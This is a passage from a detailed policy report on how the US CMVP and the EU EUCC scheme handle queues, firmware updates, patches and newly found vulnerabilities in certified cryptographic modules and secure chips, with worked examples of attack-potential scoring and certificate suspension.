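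Automation is a less likely explanation. Under NIST's Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Project (ACMVP), laboratories submit test evidence in a structured format that software can check. The project also builds a standard protocol for sending the evidence and a cloud system for processing it. Celi and colleagues' draft guide, NIST SP 1800-40, describes results from a laboratory environment and was published on 15 April 2026, well after the queue had begun to move. NIST had opened a demonstration server by May 2025, and a conference talk in April 2026 covered its plans for adopting the system, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026). NIST also expects to save time by automatically processing reports in the structured format it proposed in 2024, a simpler step than the full project.

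The project could eventually help more with patches than with new products. Lawlor notes that it aims to automate regression tests and to fit into the systems developers use to build and test each release. A vendor could then produce much of the evidence for a revalidation every time it changed its code. The CMVP would still have to decide how much of that evidence to accept without human review.

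### The queue in November 2026

Thirteen modules were waiting for review on 26 November 2026. Nine had entered that stage on or after 28 October. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025, and NIST does not say why. Reviewers normally take reports in order, so the nine recent dates suggest that a typical module now waits about a month at most.

Many modules spend longer than that in review. Of the 69 under review, 20 had been there since September or earlier. The one there longest, a hardware security module from Entrust, had been in review since 30 July. Much of the delay has therefore moved from the queue to the review.

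The sec-certs entries for four modules show how many days each spent at every stage, and how the balance between stages has changed. Finalization is the last stage before a certificate is issued.

| Module | First seen on the list | Waiting for review | Under review | Comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola encryption engine (sec-certs) | 18 December 2022 | 344 days | 337 days | At least 8 days | About 690 days, still in comments |
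| Amazon Nitro security engine (sec-certs) | 24 May 2025 | 329 days | 25 days | 23 days | 377 days to finalization |
| Intel network controller module (sec-certs) | 7 June 2025 | 250 days | 50 days | 41 days | 341 days to finalization |
| DigiCert kernel module (sec-certs) | 21 March 2026 | 36 days | 15 days | 30 days | 81 days to finalization |

Amazon's module spent seven times as long in the queue as in review and comments combined, while DigiCert's spent less than half its total time in the queue. The DigiCert figure could be up to 15 days too low, because sec-certs has no copies of the list from 6 to 20 March 2026. DigiCert's case was also unusually fast, which makes it a poor basis for other vendors' plans.

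Two later submissions took longer. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic, which sells validated encryption software, had submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate before the end of the year. More than six months after submission, the module was still in comment resolution. An Entrust software module joined the list on 12 June and cleared the fee stage in three days, according to sec-certs. In late November, more than five months after joining the list, it was also in comment resolution. Adding two to four months of testing to the government's three to six months or more gives the estimate of five months to a year. Hardware at the higher security levels may well take longer.

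Comment rounds are the hardest part to predict. A set of Fortinet wireless access points reached this stage by 30 November 2025 and was still there in May 2026. Between April and early May, the file passed between the CMVP and the laboratory four times, according to sec-certs. Each side answered within about ten days, so the delay came from the number of exchanges. A vendor can reduce that number by submitting a more complete report.

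FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, makes the position sound worse by still referring to a "big" backlog. FedRAMP (2026) counts 285 modules in active review and 234 in laboratories in July 2026. It treats all of these as backlog, including modules whose laboratories have yet to finish testing or answer questions, but a programme that processes hundreds of modules will always have many in progress. The 285 is also higher than the 244 that sec-certs recorded on 24 July, and FedRAMP does not give the exact date of its count. The rise in completed FIPS 140-3 certifications, from 19 in spring 2024 to FedRAMP's July figure of 614, is a better indication of the CMVP's progress, though some of those certifications were interim.

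### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical after 21 September 2026, regardless of when they were issued. The CMVP was still validating modules under the old standard in May 2024, so some vendors waited over a year for certificates that stayed active for little more than two years.

Demand for testing rose well before the deadline. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2024) shows 156 modules in laboratories on 20 June 2024, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025) shows 237 on 14 February 2025. Every count since then has been above 220. Vendors replacing old modules probably account for much of the increase, although the lists do not record why a vendor seeks a certificate. The CMVP's list stayed at around 200 modules throughout September 2026, with no last-minute rush, which makes sense because a vendor that needed a certificate by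 the deadline had to submit months earlier. The queue could grow again if many of the 226 modules that were in laboratories in late November reach the CMVP at once.

Customers whose replacement modules were late had to choose between two kinds of non-compliance. FedRAMP lets cloud providers keep the historical module or switch to one still awaiting validation, but they must record either choice as an open vulnerability. It declines to advise them which to choose. NIST recommends that existing systems stay with the FIPS 140-2 module until a replacement is available. The EAC's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had warned in June that the transition would also be a challenge for voting-system testing.

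### How long a patch waits

None of these figures shows how long the CMVP takes to approve a security fix on the CVE route. Its public list covers only full submissions and UPDTs, the two types that lead to a new certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) covers those two in one section on queues and "all other submissions", including CVE and NSRL, in another. The second group has no equivalent public list.

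These submissions should be quicker to process, because the laboratory repeats fewer tests and reviewers have less to read. But the same small programme also handles the main queue, and fixes may be delayed when it concentrates on that queue. In its May 2024 plan, which Corsec reproduces, the CMVP promised to spend all its review time on interim validations and on reports already in the comment stage. It agreed to accept CVE and NSRL submissions for interim certificates, but did not say when it would review them.

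Outsiders could estimate the delay by comparing the date a vendor released a fix with the date the new version appeared on the certificate. That would measure the delay customers experience, but it would not separate the CMVP's time from the time the vendor and laboratory took before submitting. NIST has the dates needed to separate the two and could publish the median wait for each route without naming any vendor.

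The public figures do apply to a fix that does not qualify for the CVE route. Version 2.1 of the invented module in the earlier example combined a signature fix with a new feature and needed a UPDT. Even at DigiCert's speed, it would spend nearly three months at the CMVP, on top of laboratory time, and six months would not be unusual.

On 17 July 2026, STMicroelectronics obtained an EU certificate for the repaired firmware of the TPM with the timing flaw. More than four months later, on 26 November, a TPM from the same product line was still on NIST's list, and NIST had been waiting for answers from the TPM's laboratory since 13 November. The list gives no firmware version, so customers cannot tell from it whether the pending US certificate will cover the repair.

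## How the EU scheme handles updates to a certified product

A vendor that updates a product certified under the EUCC must show a certification body how the change affects the certificate's assurance. The existing certificate remains valid if the body rules the change minor, but after a major change a laboratory must re-evaluate the product and the new version needs a new certificate. Fixes for exploitable vulnerabilities normally count as major. To avoid delaying urgent fixes, vendors can have their patching process certified in advance, but the rules expressly allow a fix to be released during re-evaluation only if the flaw is critical.

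### What the EUCC replaced

The EUCC grew out of SOG-IS, an agreement under which European countries ran their own Common Criteria schemes and recognised each other's certificates. According to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, 17 member states used that framework. The EUCC has applied since 27 February 2025. ENISA announced the first certificates, from France, that April. In July it announced the first at "substantial", the lower of the scheme's two assurance levels.

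The national schemes had time to finish certifications already under way, but they have not been able to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. Certification bodies can still review older national certificates, but any replacement must be an EUCC certificate, so a vendor with a national certificate moves to the EUCC at its next major update. For example, the flawed STMicroelectronics TPM firmware predates the EUCC, while the repaired version has an EUCC certificate.

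### The impact analysis report

The European Commission set out the rules for updates in Annex IV of the EUCC regulation. A certificate holder can request a review if the product has changed, if the certificate has less than nine months left, or if the holder wants the laboratory to repeat the vulnerability assessment. After a change, the holder sends the certification body an impact analysis report. The report describes each change, lists the evaluation documents it affects, explains how the developer has revised them, and gives a conclusion about the effect on assurance. The certification body then checks that conclusion.

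Certification bodies divide this work differently. Under *Maintenance* (2025), the procedure of the French agency ANSSI, either the product's developer or the company that sponsored the evaluation writes the report. The laboratory may give ANSSI an opinion based only on that report. It cannot reopen any part of the evaluation to decide whether a change is minor, unless the development or production environment has changed. At Combitech, a Swedish company with both a certification body and a laboratory, the laboratory writes the report and the certification body reviews it (Combitech, 2026).

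ANSSI's approach is quick, but it depends on the vendor noticing every consequence of its change. The US programme checks more, because a laboratory compares the source code even on the lightest route for code changes.

ANSSI also requires vendors to compare the new version with the certified one, even if they have released other versions in between. For firmware that changes often, each report therefore has to cover every change since certification. However, vendors can analyse a new release without waiting for a ruling on the previous one. In the US programme, a revalidation cannot build on an earlier one that is still in the queue.

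### How certification bodies tell minor changes from major ones

The original regulation told certification bodies to classify changes as minor or major by their impact but did not define either class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* added definitions in December 2025. A minor change "does not adversely impact" the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a major change "may adversely impact" it. Both definitions include changes to the product's environment. They also overlap, because a change that could do harm but turns out to be harmless fits both. In practice, the classification depends on how confident the certification body is, when it rules, that the change is harmless.

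The Commission gives examples in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation:

- Minor changes include editorial corrections, changes around the product that leave the certified part alone, and changes that do not affect the evidence behind the certificate.
- Major changes include most changes to the assurance requirements the vendor claims, changes to security controls at the development site that could affect the product, and changes made to resolve an exploitable vulnerability.

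Security fixes do not fit easily into a definition of major changes based on harm, because they should make the product safer. *Comments on Draft EUCC Implementing Act* (August 2025), from the industry association Eurosmart, argued that the definition should cover changes that affect assurance in either direction. The Commission kept the word "adversely", reasoning in the recitals that even a narrow bug fix can have unpredictable effects. That justifies testing a fix, but Eurosmart's wording would have made it clearer why security fixes count as major changes.

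"Exploitable" also has a narrower meaning in Common Criteria than usual. A vulnerability counts as residual, not exploitable, if using it would take a stronger attacker than the evaluation considered. The fix for a flaw that takes great skill to exploit could therefore be major for a chip certified at AVA_VAN 5 and minor for one certified at AVA_VAN 2. Vendors that seek the strongest certificates are likely to need re-evaluation for more of their fixes.

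Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. The Commission sets no limit, but Combitech treats more than 30 minor changes as a major change. A vendor that made one minor change a month would pass that limit after two and a half years, halfway through a five-year certificate. A fixed number is easy to plan around, but it is a poor measure of risk, since one change to how a chip stores keys is riskier than 31 spelling corrections.

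To help certification bodies rule consistently, ENISA published its *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) two days after the Commission adopted the definitions. The guidelines give practical examples of when a laboratory needs to repeat earlier work, mainly in vulnerability analysis. Combitech follows them but adds its own interpretations, including the limit of 30. It also treats most changes to software outside the certified boundary as minor if the interfaces and security behaviour stay the same. However, replacing a cryptographic module outside the boundary is a major change if the certified product relies on that module to meet its own security requirements.

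### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

Annex IV has three ordinary routes for keeping a certificate up to date.

| Route | When it applies | Laboratory work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The change is minor | Usually none | The certificate stays in place and the certification body adds a maintenance report |
| Re-evaluation | The change is major | Renewed evaluation, reusing earlier results that still apply | If successful, a new certificate and certification report |
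| Re-assessment | The product is unchanged but the threats have changed | Mainly a new vulnerability analysis | The certification body confirms, replaces or withdraws the certificate |

**Maintenance** gives the new version the same standing and expiry date as the old one, but does not update the security assessment. In its maintenance reports, ANSSI certifies that the changed product is as resistant as the original was on the day it was certified, but warns that nobody has analysed the new version against attacks that have appeared since. A buyer could easily mistake a recent maintenance report for a recent security test.

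When a vendor changes how or where it makes a product, a laboratory may need to do some work before the certification body decides whether the change is minor. If a vendor adds a production site, for example, ANSSI has a laboratory evaluate the affected controls. Since December 2025, the EU rules have allowed every certification body to order this kind of partial evaluation and base its decision on the result.

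Re-evaluation at ANSSI begins with a letter refusing maintenance. The vendor must then submit a complete new evaluation request under the normal certification procedure. The laboratory uses the impact analysis to estimate the cost and reuses as much of its earlier work as possible.

Even a small security fix can subject the whole product to newer requirements, because the laboratory must use the evaluation documents in force when the re-evaluation starts. In December 2025 the European Commission updated several of these documents, including the guide for rating attacks on smart cards. The US programme has a similar rule for its UPDT route, but exempts vulnerability fixes on the CVE route from most new guidance.

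Annex IV sets no deadline for the laboratory or the certification body to finish a re-evaluation. For the repaired STMicroelectronics TPM, about two months passed between the security target and the certificate, although the laboratory may have started earlier and STMicroelectronics is an experienced applicant. At Combitech, the vendor also has to agree on a statement of work and send a purchase order after the impact analysis. Combitech needs approval from Sweden's national certification authority before it issues a certificate at the "high" level.

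A re-evaluation can also affect other companies' products. Many certificates cover a composite product, which depends on an underlying product with its own certificate. STMicroelectronics, for example, has certificates for a microcontroller and for a cryptographic library that runs on it. If a chipmaker changes the firmware of a certified chip, the vendors of products built on that chip have to work out how the change affects their own certificates.

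**Re-assessment** checks whether an unchanged chip has become easier to break. The laboratory that did the previous evaluation repeats the work that new threats could affect, especially the vulnerability analysis, and collects new evidence about the development environment where necessary. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that lasts longer. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

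The certificate holder can request a re-assessment, but few products are likely to get one otherwise. Each year, national authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of EUCC certificates, chosen by risk, and they can ask certification bodies to re-assess products as part of that check. There are about 110 certificates, so the minimum sample is four or five a year. Most certified products could therefore reach their expiry date without anyone repeating the vulnerability analysis.

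### The certified patch process

A vendor can ask for its patching process to be part of the original certification. This is optional, and Annex IV.4 of the European Commission's regulation sets out what it involves. The vendor describes how it develops and releases patches and how the product installs them. The laboratory then verifies that:

- the vendor has built the patch mechanism into the product as described
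- the certified part is separate enough that changes to other parts do not affect its security
- the mechanism works as the vendor claims and as the regulation requires

The certification body includes the outcome in its public report. At this stage the laboratory has assessed how patches reach the product, but it cannot assess patches that do not exist yet, and a sound mechanism can still install a bad patch.

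Once the product is on the market, the process covers three kinds of patch. The vendor has five working days to take the required step.

| Kind of patch | What the vendor must do | What happens to the certificate | Express permission to deploy during review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the certified boundary | Report the patch to the certification body | Nothing | Not needed |
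| Makes a predetermined minor change | Submit the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on a new version of the certificate and updates its report | No |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Submit the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation | The certification body starts work on certifying the patched version | Yes |

Annex IV.4 does not state when the five days begin, although the most natural reading is that they begin when the vendor applies the patch. It also leaves unclear whether a vendor must wait for the laboratory's review before deploying a predetermined minor change. The opening sentence suggests that the vendor need not wait, because it allows the vendor to apply any patch produced under the certified process, but permission to deploy in parallel with the review appears only in the clause on critical vulnerabilities, which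 suggests that other patches have to wait. A vendor would be wise to settle this with its certification body during the original certification.

Patches outside the certified boundary can be complicated too. Suppose a vendor replaces a cryptographic library that is outside the boundary but performs encryption for the certified part. Under the patch process, the vendor might only have to report the patch, but Combitech's rules for classifying changes treat the replacement as major and require re-evaluation. The stricter treatment makes more sense, because the certified part's security depends on that encryption.

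A critical fix may be deployed before it is certified, but Annex IV.4 contains no exception to the "strictly identical" rule for a patched product awaiting re-evaluation. A customer that may run only certified firmware therefore faces much the same choice as before. The process gives that customer better grounds for installing the patch, since a laboratory has already checked the update mechanism and must receive the patch within days.

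### Why a less serious flaw may wait longer

Under Annex IV.4, vendors cannot use these arrangements if a patch makes a major change to the certified part to fix a newly found vulnerability that has no critical effects. They have to use the ordinary review procedure instead. Fixing an exploitable vulnerability is a standard example of a major change, so this exclusion could apply to many security patches.

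Suppose a vendor with a certified patch process finds two exploitable flaws in the same chip. One lets a remote attacker take control of the chip. The other, which the vendor judges not critical, lets a local administrator read part of a secret log. Both fixes are ready on the same day, and each would take ten weeks to re-evaluate.

The vendor can release the fix for the remote attack that day, as long as it submits the patch to the laboratory within five working days. Customers have the fix throughout the ten weeks. For the log flaw, the vendor has to request a review, the certification body decides the scope of the review, and the laboratory re-evaluates the product. Customers that install only certified firmware remain exposed for at least ten weeks. They could install an uncertified fix sooner, but the vendor could not rely on the permission for critical patches.

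This difference is defensible because an untested patch might introduce a worse flaw than the one it fixes. That risk is easier to justify when attackers could already do serious damage. If the existing flaw is minor, customers lose less by waiting for the laboratory to test the patch.

The argument depends on rating each flaw correctly, but the regulation does not define "critical effects". Severity can also change when researchers combine two modest flaws into a serious attack. The STMicroelectronics timing flaw, for example, is hard to rate. Forged attestations sound critical for a TPM, but a vendor could argue for a lower rating because the attacker needs privileged access.

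The rule also gives vendors a reason to rate flaws as critical so they can deploy fixes sooner. They could also wait for a critical flaw and include less serious fixes in the same patch. The CMVP prevents this on its CVE route by allowing only the security fix and its direct consequences, but Annex IV.4 has no similar restriction. The CVE route is also open to any catalogued vulnerability, whatever its severity.

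Official guidance does little to fill this gap. ENISA's page on the scheme lists five sets of guidelines, none of them specifically about the patch process. They cover the authorisation of certification bodies and laboratories, cryptography, vulnerabilities, product series and assurance continuity. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on Vulnerability Management and Disclosure and ECCG opinion* (2025) deals with how flaws are handled and disclosed, which the next section covers.

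Combitech's procedure repeats the three permitted kinds of patch almost word for word but does not mention major fixes for non-critical flaws. Those would presumably go through its ordinary re-evaluation process, since the procedure lists security-related bug fixes as possible major changes. It recommends a separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 9569, for the patch mechanism.

In December 2025, the European Commission amended the sections of Annex IV on re-assessment and product changes but left the section on patches unchanged. This left a small inconsistency, because a minor change on the ordinary route produces no new certificate, while a predetermined minor change under the patch process can lead to a new "version" of one.

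### The same three releases under EU rules

The three releases of the invented module from the section on US revalidation make it easier to compare the two schemes.

Version 2.0.1 fixes a driver that loses temperature readings, which are used only to set the fan speed. The vendor explains this in an impact analysis report, and the certification body would probably rule that the change is minor. The certificate stays in place, as it would under the US programme's NSRL route, but under the EU scheme the vendor may not need new laboratory tests.

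Version 2.0.2 fixes a flaw that lets an attacker get a forged signature accepted. The US programme allows a reduced set of tests for this fix and updates the existing certificate. In the EU, the fix counts as major because it resolves an exploitable vulnerability, so the vendor needs a re-evaluation and a new certificate. The vendor can deploy 2.0.2 immediately if the flaw is critical and its patch process is certified.

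Version 2.1 adds a function that produces signed reports of how much the device has been used. Under Combitech's rules, a change to security functions that affects the security target always requires a new evaluation and certification. The US programme would accept this release as a UPDT.

The EU scheme is therefore lighter for harmless changes and stricter for security fixes. This makes sense if the aim is to test the code most likely to affect security, but it is less helpful to customers waiting for a fix, unless the vendor arranged a patch process before the flaw appeared.

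The December 2025 amendment allows a certification body to accept products as a series when they share the same functional basis, even if their hardware or firmware differs. This could spare vendors separate evaluations of closely related models, but a future security fix would still need its own ruling.

### How many products use the scheme

ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, the official register, lists 112 EUCC certificates. A few are for protection profiles, so slightly fewer cover actual products. The independent tracker sec-certs lists only 36, so the official register is the better source for a count. Many of the register's entries are for smart cards, passport chips and other secure chips, but it also includes routers, smart meter gateways and network cameras.

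The register does not show which certificates include a certified patch process, so a buyer who wants a chip that the vendor can patch quickly has to open the certification reports one at a time. Each report must state whether the product has such a process and give the result of the assessment. ENISA could make the search much easier by adding a field to the register.

Re-evaluation under the scheme seems to have been rare so far. Among the first 50 entries in the register, most certificate numbers end in "I-00" and only one ends in "R-01". The "I" probably stands for an initial certificate and the "R" for a revised one. Minor changes would not show up in these numbers because they do not lead to a new certificate. The repaired STMicroelectronics firmware also has an "I-00" number, which fits with its move from the older national scheme.

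### International rules and the US Common Criteria scheme

Most of these procedures predate the EU scheme. Countries in the international Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) already followed shared rules for maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment, which Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) presents as a minimum that each country can add to. The Commission drew on these rules and on SOG-IS documents when it defined minor and major changes. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), which covers Sweden's national scheme, similarly describes the aim as extending a certificate to an updated version without a completely new certification.

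The international rules have long relied on certification bodies in different countries to classify changes consistently. The EU went further by putting the definitions into law and publishing examples, although individual bodies still make some rules of their own, such as Combitech's limit of 30 changes. The EU scheme also has a certified patch process, while the international document covers maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment but has no separate category for patches.

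The United States takes part in the arrangement through the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs. NIAP must follow the same minimum rules as the European schemes, but it can add its own requirements. It certifies whole IT products under Common Criteria, while the CMVP, a separate program, validates the cryptographic modules inside them. A vendor with both US certificates may therefore need two decisions on the same firmware update, one about the product and one about its cryptography.

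International recognition can add a step for European vendors. Combitech's certificates gain recognition under the arrangement only after Sweden's national certification body has overseen the individual certification, and only up to EAL2. A vendor that needs a new certificate after a major change would presumably need that oversight again before customers outside Europe could rely on the new certificate.

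## How the EU scheme responds to a newly found flaw

When someone finds a flaw in a product with an EUCC certificate, the vendor has to work out how strong an attacker would need to be to exploit it. If the attacker would need to be stronger than the evaluation considered, the certificate stays valid. Otherwise, the vendor has to propose a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. The rules set few fixed deadlines for these steps. There is no public sign that any certification body has suspended or withdrawn an EUCC certificate because of a flaw.

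### From the first report to the review

The European Commission set out the procedure in Chapter VI of the EUCC regulation (Articles 32 to 39). Vendors must publish a way for users and security researchers to report flaws. They must also look out for vulnerability information themselves, including information about known dependencies of their product. Once a vendor learns of a potential flaw, these steps follow:

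| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record the potential flaw and analyse its impact | Vendor | A time "appropriate" to how exploitable and critical the flaw is |
| Warn the holders of certificates that depend on the product | Vendor | None stated |
| Report a flaw that is likely to affect the product's conformity | Vendor | "Without undue delay" |
| Propose a remedy | Vendor | None stated |
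| Review the certificate | Certification body, with the laboratory if necessary | None stated |
| Inform the national authority | Certification body | None stated |
| Inform ENISA and the other national authorities | National authority | None stated |

The vendor's report covers the flaw's effect on the product, how close or available an attack is, and whether a remedy exists. Where relevant, it also explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and the vendor must restrict who sees that part. The certification body leaves those details out when it informs the national authority, but the authority can demand them in an investigation.

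Authorities in other countries can then ask their own certification bodies whether the flaw affects other certified products. This would help with a flaw like the one in the TPM reference code, because several vendors may have copied that code into their products.

Flexible timing makes sense for the impact analysis, because an attack on hardware can take months to reproduce. It is harder to justify for warning other vendors, which requires no research. ENISA published guidelines on this chapter in February 2025. The guidelines ask vendors to notify the certification body if attackers may already be exploiting a flaw, and to keep their impact analysis reports for at least five years, according to *EUCC cyber certification scheme enters early adopter phase* (2025), a summary by YesWeHack, a company that runs bug bounty programmes.

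### Where the 30-day limit applies

Under Article 28 of the regulation, if a certified product does not meet the scheme's requirements, the vendor has up to 30 days to propose a remedy. If it proposes nothing suitable, the certification body must suspend or withdraw the certificate. This limit is not a deadline for fixing flaws, because the last paragraph of Article 28 excludes vulnerabilities, and Chapter VI covers them instead.

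A vendor that handles a flaw badly can still face a similar limit under Article 29. If the certification body finds that a vendor has not followed Chapter VI, it gives the vendor up to 30 days to correct this. A vendor that hid a serious flaw for six months would face this deadline once the certification body found out, but one that reported the same flaw promptly and then spent six months on a difficult fix might not.

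The boundary is unclear because Chapter VI uses words such as "appropriate" and "undue". The certification body has to decide that the vendor was too slow before it can start the 30-day period. Repeated or continued breaches lead to withdrawal.

### Attack potential

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack requires, and a higher score means a harder attack. For smart cards and similar chips, including TPMs, evaluators use ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). They give points for six factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment, and the use of open samples or samples with known secrets, on which an attacker can practise.

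Evaluators rate each attack in two phases. Identification covers developing the attack and demonstrating it for the first time, and exploitation covers repeating it, for example after someone has published a script. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a version of the method from outside the EUCC's own document series, defines the final score as the sum of both phases.

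The easiest attack against a product determines how strong the product is. The table pairs the score bands from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chip technology, with the corresponding AVA_VAN levels.

| Score of the easiest attack | Strongest attacker the product resists | Highest AVA_VAN level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 |
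| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

These bands apply only to smart cards and similar devices. The general method, in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), has different tables and does not score the two phases separately, so a score of 22 means something different for a smart card than for a network router.

### One flaw, two certificates

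Suppose two secure chips contain the same flawed circuit. Chip A is certified at AVA_VAN level 4 and chip B at level 5. Researchers discover that they can extract a key by measuring the circuit's electromagnetic emissions. The points below are invented, but they follow the structure of the smart card method.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
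| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Open samples | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **10** |

The attack scores 27 points. Chip A only has to resist attacks that score below 25, so the flaw is a residual vulnerability, meaning that exploiting it takes a stronger attacker than the chip's certificate covers. Chip B has to resist attacks that score below 31, so the same flaw is exploitable there and the vendor has to propose a remedy.

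The attack works equally well on both chips, but chip A's vendor can keep its certificate without changing anything because the certificate never covered an attacker this capable. A buyer who sees that the certificate is still in force might wrongly conclude that the attack fails against chip A.

A residual flaw can also become exploitable later. If someone publishes detailed instructions and the equipment becomes cheaper, the score might fall from 27 to 23. The attack would then breach chip A's certificate as well. The vendor therefore has to keep monitoring residual flaws in case changes in the product's operating environment make them exploitable.

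That duty only helps with flaws the vendor knows about, and evaluators do not have to report every residual flaw they find. Guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that hosts the national certification body, requires them to report only those in the next category of attack potential. In an evaluation at AVA_VAN level 2, which covers Basic attackers, they would report a flaw that requires Enhanced-Basic potential but could leave out one that requires Moderate potential. FMV reasons that evaluators would rarely recognise the most difficult attacks as potential vulnerabilities.

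### Who checks the score

The vendor is responsible for the first analysis and has a financial interest in the result. If chip B's vendor could justify four more points, the score would rise to 31, the flaw would become residual, and the vendor would avoid a re-evaluation and the risk of losing its certificate. People can reasonably disagree about some of the factors, such as how much expertise an attack requires.

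The vendor has to write a formal report only if its analysis shows that the flaw is likely to affect the product's conformity. A vendor that rates a flaw as residual may therefore never have to show its calculation to anyone. The certification body can ask for information about any potential vulnerability, but it first has to learn of it. Public research makes this more likely, since certification bodies have to monitor vulnerability information that could affect products they have certified.

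Having the laboratory check every score within a few points of the limit would be a modest improvement. The laboratory already knows the product, and the check would cost much less than a re-evaluation.

### What can happen to the certificate

When a vendor proposes a remedy, the certification body reviews the certificate. The remedy determines the scope of the review. Article 13 allows four final outcomes, and the body can suspend the certificate while it waits for the vendor to act.

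| Decision | Typical case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The flaw turns out to be residual | The certificate continues |
| Suspend | The vendor is still working on a remedy | The certificate stays valid, with a public warning |
| Replace with the same scope | The repaired version passes re-evaluation | The old certificate ends and a new one runs for longer |
| Replace with a different scope | The vendor removes the flawed function from the certified boundary | The old certificate ends and a new one covers less |
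| Withdraw | No remedy exists | The certificate ends |

Article 35 requires the certification body to withdraw a certificate when a flaw is not residual and has no remedy. Withdrawal is most likely for flaws in a chip's circuits or permanent memory, which firmware updates cannot always correct. If chip B's flaw had no remedy, the certification body would have to withdraw the chip's level 5 certificate. The vendor could presumably apply for a new certificate at level 4, since the chip still resists attacks that score below 25. The European Commission explains in the recitals that reducing a certificate's scope requires a new certificate, so that users can see what is still covered.

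Replacement leaves customers who are slow to update with uncertified firmware, as in the US programme. Withdrawal gives buyers less direct notice than suspension does. The certification body must inform the national authority and ENISA, and the authority informs the market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU law. The vendor must stop promoting the product as certified, but Article 14 does not require anyone to contact customers who have already bought it. They could keep using it without knowing that its certificate has ended, unless they check ENISA's website.

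The rules on publishing flaws have a further gap. When a certificate ends, Article 39 requires the vendor to register any "publicly known and remediated" vulnerability in a public database. Read literally, this excludes flaws with no remedy, which are the ones buyers most need to know about.

### What suspension means

A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, starting the day after its decision. If it decides on 1 March 2027, the suspension begins on 2 March and can last through 12 April. The national authority can extend the suspension in justified cases, up to a total of one year.

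When a certification body suspends a certificate, it must tell the vendor why, what action it requires and how long the suspension will last. The vendor must tell its customers about the suspension and the reasons for it, and make both public, but it can withhold sensitive information and anything that would create a security risk. ENISA must also show the certificate as suspended on its website.

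Article 30 provides that suspension does not affect the certificate's validity. This sounds contradictory, but the two statuses have different practical effects:

- The vendor must immediately stop promoting the product as certified.
- A customer whose contract requires a valid certificate can argue that the product still meets the contract.
- The certificate's expiry date probably does not move, because nothing in the regulation pauses the period of validity.
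- Certificates for other products that depend on the suspended one are not suspended automatically.

It is less clear whether a product can still be used while its certificate is suspended. The Commission's recitals describe suspension as limiting both the promotion and the use of a product, but the articles restrict only promotion. A hospital whose equipment contains a chip with a suspended certificate would therefore have to decide for itself whether to keep using the chip. An organisation that wants a firmer rule can refer in its contracts to certificates that are "in force and not suspended".

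Forty-two days is also shorter than the roughly two months that the repaired STMicroelectronics firmware needed. If a certification body suspends a certificate as soon as it learns of a flaw, it will often need an extension before the repaired version is ready. Article 30 does not specify what happens if the full year passes without a remedy. The certification body would presumably have to withdraw the certificate or let it return to normal status.

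Suspension is optional while a vendor works on a fix, so a certificate can remain in force, with no public warning, even though the vendor and the certification body both know that the product has an exploitable flaw. This can be justified because announcing a suspension tells attackers that the product has a serious weakness, even if the vendor withholds the technical details. Customers may be safer without the announcement if the flaw is still secret and a fix is a few weeks away, but not if attackers already know about the flaw.

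### Flaws in shared components

A flaw in one certified chip can affect many other certified products. For example, two smart card products in ENISA's register use the same Infineon security controller, IFX_CCI_000010h, so a flaw in it could affect both. One is a Java Card platform from Thales, and the other is a card that follows a specification from gematik, Germany's digital health agency.

When a vulnerability may affect a composite product, the vendor of the underlying product must warn the holders of certificates that depend on the underlying product. The duty covers *potential* vulnerabilities, so the vendor should not wait until it has finished its own analysis. The certificate holders can then start work early, although some warnings will turn out to be false alarms.

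Each vendor has to analyse the flaw for its own product, and the results may differ. Suppose the flaw is in the part of a chip that performs RSA encryption. A passport that contains the chip but uses only elliptic-curve cryptography would not be affected, so it could keep its certificate. A payment card that uses the same chip for RSA might be exploitable and could lose its certificate, unless its own software blocks the attack.

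Timing is a bigger problem. The card vendor may be unable to repair its product until the chip vendor has produced a fix, and a laboratory may then have to evaluate the chip before the card. The move from the national schemes also creates some uncertainty. The duty to warn applies to holders of EUCC certificates, so if the underlying chip still has only a national certificate, its vendor may not have the same duty. ENISA plans to expand its guidelines to deal with composite products, which suggests that the current version does not fully cover them.

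### Routine monitoring

Certification bodies have to monitor the products they have certified, using complaints, vulnerability information and findings from other authorities, so the scheme does not rely only on vendors to report flaws. National authorities supervise the vendors, laboratories and certification bodies, partly by sampling at least 4% of certificates each year.

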